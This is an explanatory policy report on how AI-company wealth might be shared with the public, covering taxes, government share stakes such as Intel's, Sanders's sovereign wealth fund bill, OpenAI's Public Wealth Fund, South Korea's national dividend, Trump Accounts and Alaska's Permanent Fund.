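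Microsoft puts an AI assistant into office software that people were already buying. If the software costs $10 a month without the assistant and $13 with it, the AI revenue could be the extra $3 or the whole $13. If Microsoft stopped selling the cheaper version, nobody could observe the $3 difference. Nvidia's AI revenue is hard to measure for another reason. A customer can use the same chip to train a chatbot or forecast the weather, and may not decide which until after the sale.

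Several companies can also count the same dollar as revenue. Suppose Tern develops its own model and spends $5 million of its $10 million revenue on renting computers from a cloud provider, which spends $3 million of that on chips. The shops have spent $10 million, but the three companies report a combined $18 million in revenue.

| Company | Revenue | 5% of revenue | Revenue minus payments to the next company | 5% of the remainder |
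|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern (model developer) | $10 million | $500,000 | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Cloud provider | $5 million | $250,000 | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Chip maker | $3 million | $150,000 | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Total | $18 million | $900,000 | $10 million | $500,000 |

A 5% charge on every company's revenue would therefore take 9% of what the shops paid. A single company that made its own chips, ran its own data centres and sold its own model would owe only $500,000 on the same sales. Google comes close to this, since it designs AI chips, builds models and rents out computers. A charge meant to share the wealth of the largest technology companies could favour them over smaller rivals that have to buy from other firms.

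The government could avoid the double counting by letting each company subtract what it paid the next one, which is roughly how value-added taxes work in Europe. Charging only the developer would be simpler, but the chip maker would pay nothing directly, even though it might be the most profitable of the three.

Even the developer's own revenue can depend on an accounting judgement. If a shop buys Tern's assistant through the cloud provider's online store for $5,000 and the store keeps $1,000, Tern might report $5,000 in revenue and a $1,000 cost, or just $4,000 in revenue. Accountants decide based on which company controls the product before the customer gets it. Their decision would change the payment under a revenue-based dividend by $50 per shop.

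### A tax on revenue or profit

If the government used a tax, Congress would set the rate, define which companies owe it and specify what they must measure. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would write the forms. Companies would normally pay in instalments and file a return after the year ends, and the IRS could audit them.

A tax on revenue works economically much like a contract for a share of revenue, except that companies can't refuse it. A company could also raise prices with less risk of losing customers, because its competitors would owe the same rate. Customers would therefore probably bear more of the cost of a general tax than of separate deals.

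A tax on profit applies to a company's sales minus the costs that the law allows it to deduct. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, including profits from AI, and a special AI tax would add to that. Congress could also leave the rate alone and set aside part of the existing receipts for a dividend, but it would have less money for everything else.

Economists generally think shareholders bear most of a tax on profits and workers bear some of it through lower pay, but they disagree about the split. Companies can reduce the tax in many ways, such as paying a foreign subsidiary for the use of patents, which moves profit to a country with a lower rate. American tax law also lets them deduct the full cost of much new equipment immediately, while in their accounts for investors they spread it over several years. A developer that keeps buying chips can therefore report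 a profit to investors and owe the IRS little.

If the government taxed only AI profit, Google and Microsoft could lower their tax through the way they divide shared costs. When the same data centre runs a search engine and a chatbot, the company has to split the cost between them, and the more it assigns to the chatbot, the less AI profit it reports.

Losses can reduce the tax for years after they occur. Tern lost $5 million in its second year. Suppose it makes a $4 million profit in its third. Under existing corporate tax rules, it could use past losses to cancel up to 80% of that profit, leaving $800,000 to tax. A 5% AI tax with the same rules would raise $40,000 instead of $200,000, and Tern would still have $1.8 million of losses to use later. OpenAI's documents projected $44 billion in total losses from 2023 to 2029, according to Lichtenberg. If that forecast is right, a profit tax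 might raise nothing from the best-known AI company this decade and little for some time afterwards.

Taxing tokens would avoid arguments about profit, but a fixed charge per token would raise the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. A charge of one cent per thousand tokens could triple the price of a simple translation service but would hardly matter to a law firm using an expensive model.

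### Shares given voluntarily

To give shares away, a company's board would normally vote to create them and then transfer them to the Treasury or a public fund. The Treasury would receive no cash until the company paid a dividend or the government sold some of the shares.

The company's other owners bear the cost through dilution, as each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. Tern would create about 52,600 new shares to give the government 5%.

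An investor with 100,000 shares would go from owning 10% of Tern to owning 9.5%. How much money she loses depends on what the government pays for its shares:

| Government pays per new share | Value of each share afterwards | Loss to an investor with 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $57.00 | $300,000 |
| $30 | $58.50 | $150,000 |
| $60 | $60.00 | Nothing |

At $60 a share, Tern receives as much cash as the new shares are worth, so the investor owns a smaller percentage of a more valuable company. She still loses some voting power. If Tern gives the new shares away, an employee with 1,000 shares loses $3,000, even if she had no say in the decision. Founders could prevent this loss by donating shares they already own, because Tern would not have to create new ones.

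The table assumes that the gift doesn't change what investors think Tern is worth. They might value the shares less because they fear political interference, or more because they expect the government to protect a company it partly owns. If the price rose by more than about 5%, the existing owners would gain more than they gave away.

A 5% stake could also give the government less than it seems to. A company could hand over non-voting shares, or shares in a subsidiary that owns few of its valuable products. It could also dilute the government's stake later by issuing new shares. If Tern sold new investors a tenth of the enlarged company, the government's 5% would become 4.5%. AI developers raise money often, so dilution would matter unless the agreement promised the government extra shares each time.

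If the company loses money, it owes the government nothing as a shareholder, but if the losses continue, the shares may become worthless. Sanders's tax payable in shares would dilute existing owners in the same way, but at 50% the company would have to issue as many new shares as it already had.

### Shares in exchange for federal money: Intel

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department in connection with $8.87 billion of federal payments, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors. About $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reports that the shares came to 9.9% of the company, counting shares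 that Intel might have to issue in future.

The government was to receive the CHIPS Act shares as it paid out the grants. The Secure Enclave shares went into escrow, where a third party holds them until Intel receives the payments. If some payments are never made, the department still gets half of the leftover shares for free. It also received warrants, which give it the right to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%.

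The department must vote with Intel's board on most questions, so the government became a major shareholder without much formal power over the company. The department had to keep the shares for a year and can now sell them only through large offerings to many investors.

The deal was unusual because Intel had already won the CHIPS Act grants. It had received only about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration put the rest on hold, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). In return for its stake, the government agreed to pay the money faster and released Intel from many of the conditions attached to it.

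Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion on the day the board approved the deal. If Intel would have received the grants anyway, its shareholders gave up the whole $11 billion. If the administration could have withheld the money forever, the shareholders exchanged $11 billion in shares for $8.9 billion in cash and lost about $2 billion.

Intel's board may not have felt free to refuse. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarised court documents reported by the magazine WIRED. According to Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won improvements, including immediate release of the grants. A shareholder is suing the board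 and the department, and a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

The government's Intel stake has been a good but volatile investment so far. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculated that the stake, including shares in escrow, was worth about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November. On the later date, it was still worth 2.75 times what the government paid. But Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the shares have produced no dividend income for the Treasury to pass on.

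Commerce has since taken the same approach with nine quantum computing companies, agreeing to give them about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares, including a reported 1% of the chip maker GlobalFoundries, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). The government could put a similar condition in a contract with an AI developer. But if it paid $1 billion for services worth $900 million and received $100 million in shares, taxpayers would have paid full price for the shares.

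### A share of sales in exchange for permission: Nvidia

In August 2025 the administration required Nvidia and its competitor AMD to pay the government 15% of their chip sales in China in exchange for export licences (Fortune, 2025). In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there if it paid 25% of the proceeds (Caixin Global, 2025).

American law bars taxes on exports, so the government needed another way to collect the money. It planned to send Nvidia's H200 chips, which are mainly made in Taiwan, through the United States for a security review and tax them as imports on the way in, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Stocktwits' *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the H200 and some other advanced chips in January 2026, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some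 semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia could also ship no more than half as many H200s to China as it sold to American customers, Dataconomy reported.

A 25% tariff can raise less than a 25% share of the proceeds. Suppose Nvidia wants to keep $30,000 per chip. If it owed a quarter of the proceeds, it would have to charge $40,000 and hand over $10,000. With a tariff on a declared value of $30,000, it could charge $37,500 and pay $7,500. A lower declared value would reduce the tariff, so customs officials would have to check declared values. In both cases, Chinese buyers bear the cost if they accept the higher price, and Nvidia's shareholders bear it if they don't.

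Giving Nvidia permission to sell H200 chips to China cost the Treasury nothing, but the US government couldn't make China buy them. A Commerce official told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described limited deliveries in August. China had been refusing most of the chips, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

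Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper range, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported the halt on 18 November. If the tariff applied to the full value of those sales, it would have raised $600 million, but there is no public figure for what the government collected. Jensen Huang, who had arranged the deal with Trump, had stepped down as chief executive on 12 November. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reported that he returned on 23 November, but there has been no public report that shipments resumed.

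A dividend funded this way would have lost its income within months. The charge depended on sales of one product in one foreign market, and either country's government or the company could end those sales.

### What AI developers need from the government

Intel was in trouble when it made its deal. It had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and another $3.7 billion in the first half of 2025, according to PBS. Some AI developers lose money too, but investors have been eager to fund them. In June 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, increased its planned share sales to $84.75 billion, Reuters reported. That is more than nine times what Intel received in its deal.

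Federal money could still be useful to AI companies. OpenAI has discussed loan guarantees for chip plants with the government, though Altman said it had not sought them for data centres. A guarantee is a promise to repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender charges less interest. A guarantee that cut the rate on a $10 billion loan by two percentage points would save the borrower $200 million a year. The government could reasonably ask for shares in return, but it would also risk having to repay the $10 billion itself.

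Government permission is probably worth more to the developers than money. The administration has already imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay a release. The Pentagon also moved to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it asked for limits on military uses of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. A developer with that label could lose government customers. A company under such pressure might give up 5% of its shares and describe the transfer as voluntary.

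## Which worked-out plans exist?

Congress could also order companies to hand over shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders has written a bill that would take half of every large AI company. The administration has published no comparable plan. The other proposals come from AI executives, researchers and politicians, and most leave out basic details such as who would pay or how much.

Sanders (2026) described his plan in a Senate speech on 1 June. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June, and it went to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, showed one sponsor and no further action as of mid-August. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

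### Who would pay under Sanders's bill

A company would owe the tax if its receipts from AI were more than $200 million a year. The bill counts four kinds of business as AI: data centres, the chips and other hardware that go into them, advanced robotics, and "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 calculations to train. Both Nvidia and OpenAI would therefore owe the tax. The Treasury would adjust the calculation threshold every year as training methods improve.

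Tern, with $10 million in sales, would owe nothing. If it grew to more than twenty times that size, whether it owed anything would depend on how it built its bookkeeping assistant. The Treasury would have to decide in its regulations whether a company that sells a product based on someone else's large model is "distributing" that model.

The full requirement also applies as soon as a company crosses the threshold. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe the government no shares, while one with $201 million would owe as many as it already had outstanding. A company nearing the threshold late in the year might well turn customers away to stay below it. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help, because the bill adds together the receipts of businesses under common control. Moving the headquarters abroad usually wouldn't help either. The bill would still treat the company as American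 if its old shareholders owned most of the new one, unless it did substantial business in its new home country.

Google and Microsoft sell much more than AI, so the bill would require each company to split off its AI business within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the split. The public would then own half of the AI business and none of the rest. AT&T had much longer, about two years, to carry out its break-up in the 1980s, even though its local telephone companies were easier to tell apart from its long-distance service than Google's AI is from its search engine.

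The bill's separation rules could also reach much further than Sanders describes. They would bar any business outside AI from holding an AI company, but the bill doesn't define "held". Read literally, the rule could force Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI, and it might even stop an ordinary investment fund from owning AI shares.

### How much they would pay

Each company would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own 50% of it. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the government's half would be worth $426 billion, ten times the 5% stake the company reportedly discussed.

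The company would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. A founder couldn't donate some of his own instead, so employees and pension funds would lose the same proportion of their holdings as he would. The company would have to issue the shares even if its own rules limited the number or required a shareholder vote. If it had several classes of share, the Treasury would get half of each, including any special shares with extra votes that founders use to keep control.

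Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the government, so the government would always own half. This prevents the dilution that would shrink a donated 5% stake, but it makes raising money expensive.

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, with the government and private owners holding $50 billion each. It sells investors $10 billion of new shares at a fair price, which raises its value to $110 billion. The government still owns half, which is worth $55 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves the original private owners with $45 billion. They have lost $5 billion, and the government has gained it without putting in any money.

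Companies would probably borrow more and sell fewer shares as a result. Borrowing is risky for a developer that is losing money, because it must pay interest whether or not its next model succeeds. The same rule would apply to shares for employees, including those promised before the bill became law, so paying engineers in stock would also cost the owners more.

A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's stake to 60%. Large buyers of AI products would have to report what they bought and from whom, to help the tax agency find companies that should be paying. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets the threshold for reporting at $25 million of purchases, but the bill itself uses a figure from existing tax law that rises with inflation.

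### Who would control the shares

The shares would go into a Treasury fund run by a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members to five-year terms, with the Senate's approval. Besides a chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one member each for labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

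The president would fill four of the seats from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the other three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. For five of the seats, the two leaders would have to consult a committee's senior members from both parties, but they wouldn't have to follow the members' advice. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders could write every list, so the summary's phrase "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress" is generous.

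Commissioners couldn't own any part of an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although opponents could challenge that limit and other parts of the bill as unconstitutional.

The commission would cast the government's votes and put as many people as it could on each company's board. With half the votes, it could block anything that needed a majority. It could often win a vote on its own, because some shareholders in a large public company never vote, so half of all shares would be more than half of the votes cast.

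Its directors would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The government's directors could put the five goals first even when this cost the company money, and the other owners couldn't sue them for it. For example, a director could vote to delay a profitable model that she considered dangerous. Investors would take this into account when valuing the remaining shares, so more public control could make the fund less valuable.

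Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but one clause in his plan would make that harder by barring the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. Delaying new models at OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time might break this rule, and if the commission delayed only OpenAI's, customers would move to Anthropic.

### Who would receive the money

Each year, the fund could pay out 5% of its average value, minus the cost of running it. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the yearly payment could start at more than $1,000 for each person in America.

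The bill authorises Congress to spend the money, but Congress would still have to pass a law each year to do so, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone that payment. The permitted uses include direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. None of them has a fixed share, so Congress could spend the whole amount on hospitals. The bill also doesn't define who would qualify. It refers to both "the American people" and "every man, woman and child in the United States", which could be different groups because millions of people who live in the country are not citizens.

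It's also unclear where the cash would come from. An article in Fortune (2026) raised this problem for AI wealth funds in general, since the companies need a lot of cash and have uncertain prospects. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its shares, so the obvious source is company dividends. But the fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to collect $350 billion. If they paid 0.5 per cent of their value, which would be a lot for some of them, the fund would get $35 billion.

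The commission could sell shares, but it would then give up some of the control the bill is meant to secure. Or it could use its votes to push for larger dividends, which would leave the companies with less to spend on chips and research.

If the companies lost value, the fund would bear half of the loss because it would own half of the companies, and the annual payout would fall too. The Treasury wouldn't owe anyone money, but Sanders's office went further and said that the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue an AI company that is about to fail.

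### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

The bill names OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund. That is a stretch for Musk, because the remark it quotes is about the federal government sending people cheques and doesn't mention a fund. OpenAI did propose a Public Wealth Fund in its April 2026 paper, but it is very different from Sanders's fund.

The paper doesn't identify who would pay. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes the passage on the fund, which leaves "policymakers and AI companies" to work out together where its first money would come from. The Decoder also noted that the paper leaves the financing open. The passage doesn't specify the fund's target size, a rule for payouts or who would run it.

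It is clearer about investments and recipients. The fund would own a mix of long-term assets, including AI companies and businesses that use AI. Every citizen would have a stake, including people with no other investments. Returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", wording that would allow the fund to pay nothing for years.

Spreading the investments would make the fund safer. If AI shares lost half their value and nothing else changed, a fund with a fifth of its money in AI would lose 10%, while Sanders's fund, which would start with only AI shares, would lose 50%. But someone has to provide the money to buy other assets. If AI companies donated their own shares, as Altman reportedly suggested, the fund would have to sell many of them to diversify.

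OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites people to improve on them. The company had received more than 400 responses by 9 June. It also offered grants of up to $100,000 for research on these and related ideas. Altman reportedly proposed that every leading American developer give 5% of its shares, which Tom's Hardware described as a plan for an Alaska-style fund. This proposal would fill the paper's most important gap, but OpenAI has not published it as a revised version.

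Axios reported that Anthropic had argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. "Pre-distributive" means that individuals would own assets before the gains arrived, so the government would have less need to tax and redistribute them later. Giving exposed workers priority would also protect them against job loss better than equal payments would, since a call-centre worker, for example, could get more than a plumber.

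### Earlier proposals

AI researchers were working on the idea years before it reached the White House. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. The threshold would be a share of world economic output. If it were 1%, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits exceeded $1 trillion, a level no company has ever reached.

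The reasoning was that a company gives up little by promising the money while such profits are unlikely, but would resist much harder once it had them. Developers would join voluntarily but would then be legally bound. The money was meant to benefit humanity broadly, so Americans would have no special claim to it. The threshold is so high that today's developers would owe nothing, and people who lose their jobs to AI in the next few years would get no help from the plan.

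Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" proposed a national fund that would start collecting taxes immediately. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, as Gardels recounts. Private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value each year in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund each year.

Altman's tax is a slower version of what Sanders wants. If a company issued new shares each year worth 2.5% of the enlarged total, and the public kept them all, the public would own about 22% of it after ten years and half after about 28. Sanders would take half within months. But the tax would fall on all large companies, including banks and supermarkets, so it would raise money from businesses that profit from using AI as well as those that sell it. It would also have required Altman to give up much more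 than the 5% he reportedly offered to discuss in 2026.

Dario Amodei's suggestion is the closest of these to what reports described in September 2026. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he proposed that perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earns from people using its AI model should go to the government, which would redistribute it "in some way". He called this a "token tax", though he described a percentage of revenue, not a fixed charge per token. For Anthropic, 3% of annualised revenue in May 2026 would have been about $1.4 billion. Amodei acknowledged that the tax would not be in his financial interest. He didn't say who would receive the money or whether the tax would also apply to companies that sell chips or rent out computers.

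Some politicians would make AI companies pay for services instead of sending people cheques. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a fund for this in a policy roadmap. His office describes it as a way for the companies to help preserve the foundations of American innovation, which it lists as education, infrastructure and a good environment for new businesses. A laid-off worker might get retraining from such a fund, but most people would receive no payment.

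### South Korea's "national dividend"

In South Korea, record profits at Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centres, were bringing in more tax than the government had expected. On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed on Facebook that part of the excess should go to all citizens as a "national dividend". AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reported that he modelled the proposal on Norway's oil fund. He argued that the chipmakers' success rested on an industrial base that the whole nation had built over half a century.

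South Korea's presidential office disowned Kim Yongbeom's idea a day later, calling his post "a personal opinion unrelated to any internal discussion", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*. South Korean shares had fallen sharply after the post, and opposition politicians accused Kim of trying to take back companies' profits. The same newspaper, in *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?*, found it difficult to draw a direct link between the post and the fall. Still, some investors may have feared a new tax on chipmakers. Kim was talking about money from existing taxes, so the companies would have owed no more than before.

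The government then chose to invest the windfall. On 13 July, President Lee Jae Myung announced a fund for future industries and younger people (The Korea Times, *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue*, 2026). By August, officials expected it to reach at least 100 trillion won, or roughly $70 billion (Jun, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, 2026). Its purposes included education and regional development. The plan still needed the National Assembly's approval and did not include a payment to every citizen.

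The idea of a dividend returned in early December, when Kim Min-seok, chairman of the ruling Democratic Party, proposed a "K-Bonus", a payment to households from the excess tax revenue. Real household incomes were falling despite the chip boom. The party's policy chief said the government could consider the payment in a supplementary budget, while the main opposition party criticised the idea. According to *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026), a fiscal researcher said the new investment fund's rules were not flexible enough to pay for it. The K-Bonus was still a party proposal, with no approved budget.

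The American government would struggle more to copy the Korean version. Some of the best-known AI developers are losing money, so a dividend from existing taxes would have to rely on companies like Nvidia, and the United States already spends far more than it collects.

| Plan | Who would pay | How much | Who would control the money or shares | Who would receive the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
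| Windfall Clause, 2020 | AI developers that sign up | Part of any extremely large profits | Left open | People around the world |
| Altman's essay, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | 2.5% of value each year | A national fund | All adult citizens |
| Amodei's levy, 2025 | AI developers | Perhaps 3% of revenue from model use | The government | Not specified |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | All citizens |
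| South Korea's national dividend, May 2026 | Companies, through existing taxes | Part of the unexpected tax revenue | The government | All citizens |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts | 50% of shares, plus half of any later issue | Seven commissioners, with Congress deciding how to spend the payout | The public, through payments, services or both |

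## How would the money reach people?

In June 2026, two members of Trump's cabinet favored different uses for any shares that AI companies gave up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed children's Trump Accounts, people familiar with the talks told Semafor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to put them in a type of sovereign wealth fund. Neither department commented.

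Under Bessent's option, each child would own a small holding of shares that a later government couldn't easily take back. But once the government had given its shares to today's children, it would have none left for adults or for a child born in 2040. Under Lutnick's option, the government would keep the shares, so it could make payments for decades and include adults. But each new Congress could change who got the money or spend it on something else.

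Bessent's public comments fit the anonymous account. He has called Trump Accounts "the beginning of a shareholder economy", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Bessent sees more private contributions flowing into ‘Trump accounts’ for children*. But in 2025 he and Lutnick sent Trump a plan for a state fund, and the White House rejected parts of it, as CBS News' *Bessent and Lutnick sent plan for U.S. sovereign wealth fund* reported. Lutnick has since discussed a separate "national and economic security fund" to hold investments that Japan and South Korea promised in trade deals.

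### How Trump Accounts work

A Trump Account is a child's retirement account, with special rules until the year the child turns 18. Family and friends can add up to $5,000 a year between them, and charitable gifts don't count towards that limit. The money normally goes into an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. IRS rules require the fund to hold mainly American companies and charge fees of no more than 0.1% a year. From 18, the owner can withdraw the money for education, a first business or a home, but owes income tax on the gains.

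Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account. The government adds $1,000 only for citizens born from 2025 to 2028, so a ten-year-old can have an account but does not get the deposit.

Until recently, parents had to sign their children up for Trump Accounts. *The IRS Just Changed the Rules for Trump Accounts* (Rios, 2026) reports that only 7 to 8 million children had accounts by mid-September 2026, and that a study by the non-profit Commonwealth found that just 5% of eligible low- to moderate-income families had opened one. On 1 October the Treasury announced that it had automatically enrolled more than 60 million other children, but a parent still has to claim the account before any money goes in. If poorer families are also slower to claim them, an AI dividend paid into these accounts would miss many of the children who need it most.

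It would also exclude every adult. The Treasury estimates that the new rules cover about 73 million children, which leaves out nearly four in five Americans. A translator who lost her work to AI would get nothing, and a child born in 2026 couldn't withdraw the money until 2044. The accounts could give children a share of AI's long-term growth, but they are a poor way to help people who lose their jobs in the next few years.

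### Shares donated to children

Donors have begun to promise company shares to the accounts without waiting for a government stake. *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026) announced on 2 July that the Treasury would accept large gifts of publicly traded stock. OpenAI's shares didn't trade on an exchange at the time, so the company couldn't have used this route for the 5% stake it was reportedly discussing. A rule issued on 30 September lets donors give stock that children must keep for at least five years.

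Elon Musk then promised one share of SpaceX to every American under 18 in 2027. At $147.96 a share, the gift would be worth about $10.7 billion, according to Brady (2026) in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* A single company's shares are riskier than an index fund, and families couldn't sell if SpaceX got into trouble during the five years. Brady also notes that parents can't keep a particular stock out of a child's account, even if conflict-of-interest rules at work bar the family from owning it.

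Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a company it owns, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Musk urged Anthropic to give shares to the public, but the company would not say whether the fund's shares would go directly to Americans (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, 2026). On 20 November, Bessent said on television that an Anthropic founder would make a large gift to Trump Accounts within weeks. He did not name the donor or the amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026).

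These are private gifts, and the donors decide how much to give and to whom. Still, Bessent's option already has accounts and a procedure for accepting stock, while Lutnick's fund does not exist.

### Four ways to pass the money on

The government could also send people cash or spend the money itself.

| Channel | Who benefits | When | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cash payments | Everyone who meets the residence or citizenship rules | Soon after the government collects the money | A list of eligible people, their bank details, and checks for fraud |
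| Children's accounts | Children whose parents claim the account | From age 18 | The existing accounts, and a way to get more parents to claim them |
| A fund that pays from its returns | Whoever the law names, including people not yet born | Every year, though payments may be small at first | Investment managers, a payout rule and a payment system |
| General government spending | People who use the services or pay less tax | When Congress spends it | Very little that is new |

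The IRS already has bank details for many people, so cash payments would be fairly easy to start. People who earn too little to file a tax return are harder to find, but they would benefit most from an extra few hundred dollars.

General spending avoids that problem, but it would be hard to see what the AI money had paid for. If companies handed over $10 billion and Congress used it to borrow less, the public would owe less, but nobody would get a cheque. Congress could also put $10 billion of AI money into schools and take $10 billion of ordinary tax revenue out of them.

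### What a payout rule does

Many funds pay out a fixed percentage of their value every year. If a fund paid out each year's gains instead, people would get an enormous payment after a 25% rise and nothing after a fall. A fund that earns 5% a year above inflation on average can keep growing if it pays out 4%, but would gradually shrink if it paid out 7%. Sanders's bill would allow payouts of up to 5%, minus costs.

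Suppose a fund for a town of 10,000 people starts with $100 million in shares. Share prices rise by 25% after the first payment and fall by half after the second. The fund could pay out 4% of its current value, 4% of its average value over the past three years (or since it began, if it is newer than that), or a promised $400 per person.

| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share prices since the last payment | – | Up 25% | Down 50% |
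| Payment each at 4% of current value | $400 | $480 | $230 |
| Payment each at 4% of average value | $400 | $440 | $370 |
| Payment each with a fixed promise | $400 | $400 | $400 |

Under the first rule, the fund is worth $57.6 million before the third payment, and each resident's payment falls by more than half. That would be hard on a family that relied on $480, but the fund couldn't run out, because it pays less as it shrinks.

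Averaging delays the cut. The $370 payments take 6.4% of what the fund then holds. If prices stayed flat, the payment would drop to about $310 in year four and $217 in year five as the better years left the average. Under the fixed promise, residents would keep getting the full amount for a while, but if prices never recovered, the fund would run out of money within 14 years.

A fund that holds only a few technology companies could plausibly lose half its value, since the government's Intel stake fell by even more in 2026.

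### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid a dividend since 1982. In the 1970s the state received nearly $900 million from the start of large-scale oil production, and legislators quickly spent it. Voters then set up a fund to save part of the oil money for later generations. The state constitution requires Alaska to deposit at least 25% of its mineral royalties and certain other mineral income in the fund. The state can invest this principal but can't spend it.

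The Alaska Permanent Fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Its investments have earned $114.5 billion since 1977, and the state has used $51.4 billion of that for dividends and public services.

To qualify for Alaska's dividend, a person must have lived in the state for at least 12 months. Children get their own payments, and so do noncitizens with permanent US residency or refugee status. The state excludes some people, including those in prison for a felony. Residents must apply each year, and officials check the applications, which is manageable with just over 600,000 recipients.

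The dividend was $1,702 in 2024, including a $298 energy payment, then fell to $1,000 in 2025. *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that this was the lowest ever after inflation. In 2026 residents got another $1,000, plus $200 because the war with Iran had raised oil prices and the state's revenue.

The fund's investments don't explain the low payments. The fund's value rose from about $83 billion in September 2025 to $89.3 billion the following April, but the basic dividend stayed the same. Alaska used to follow a formula based on the fund's returns over five years, but politicians have set the amount since 2016. A 2018 law limits the state's annual withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value but doesn't set residents' share of that money.

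Alaska's dividend competes with other state spending because the Permanent Fund also pays for 50–60% of state operations. The 2025 dividend was expected to cost $685.3 million, less than 1% of the fund but more than the budget of any state department except education and health, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Every extra $100 per person costs nearly $70 million, which legislators could otherwise spend on teachers or roads. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years.

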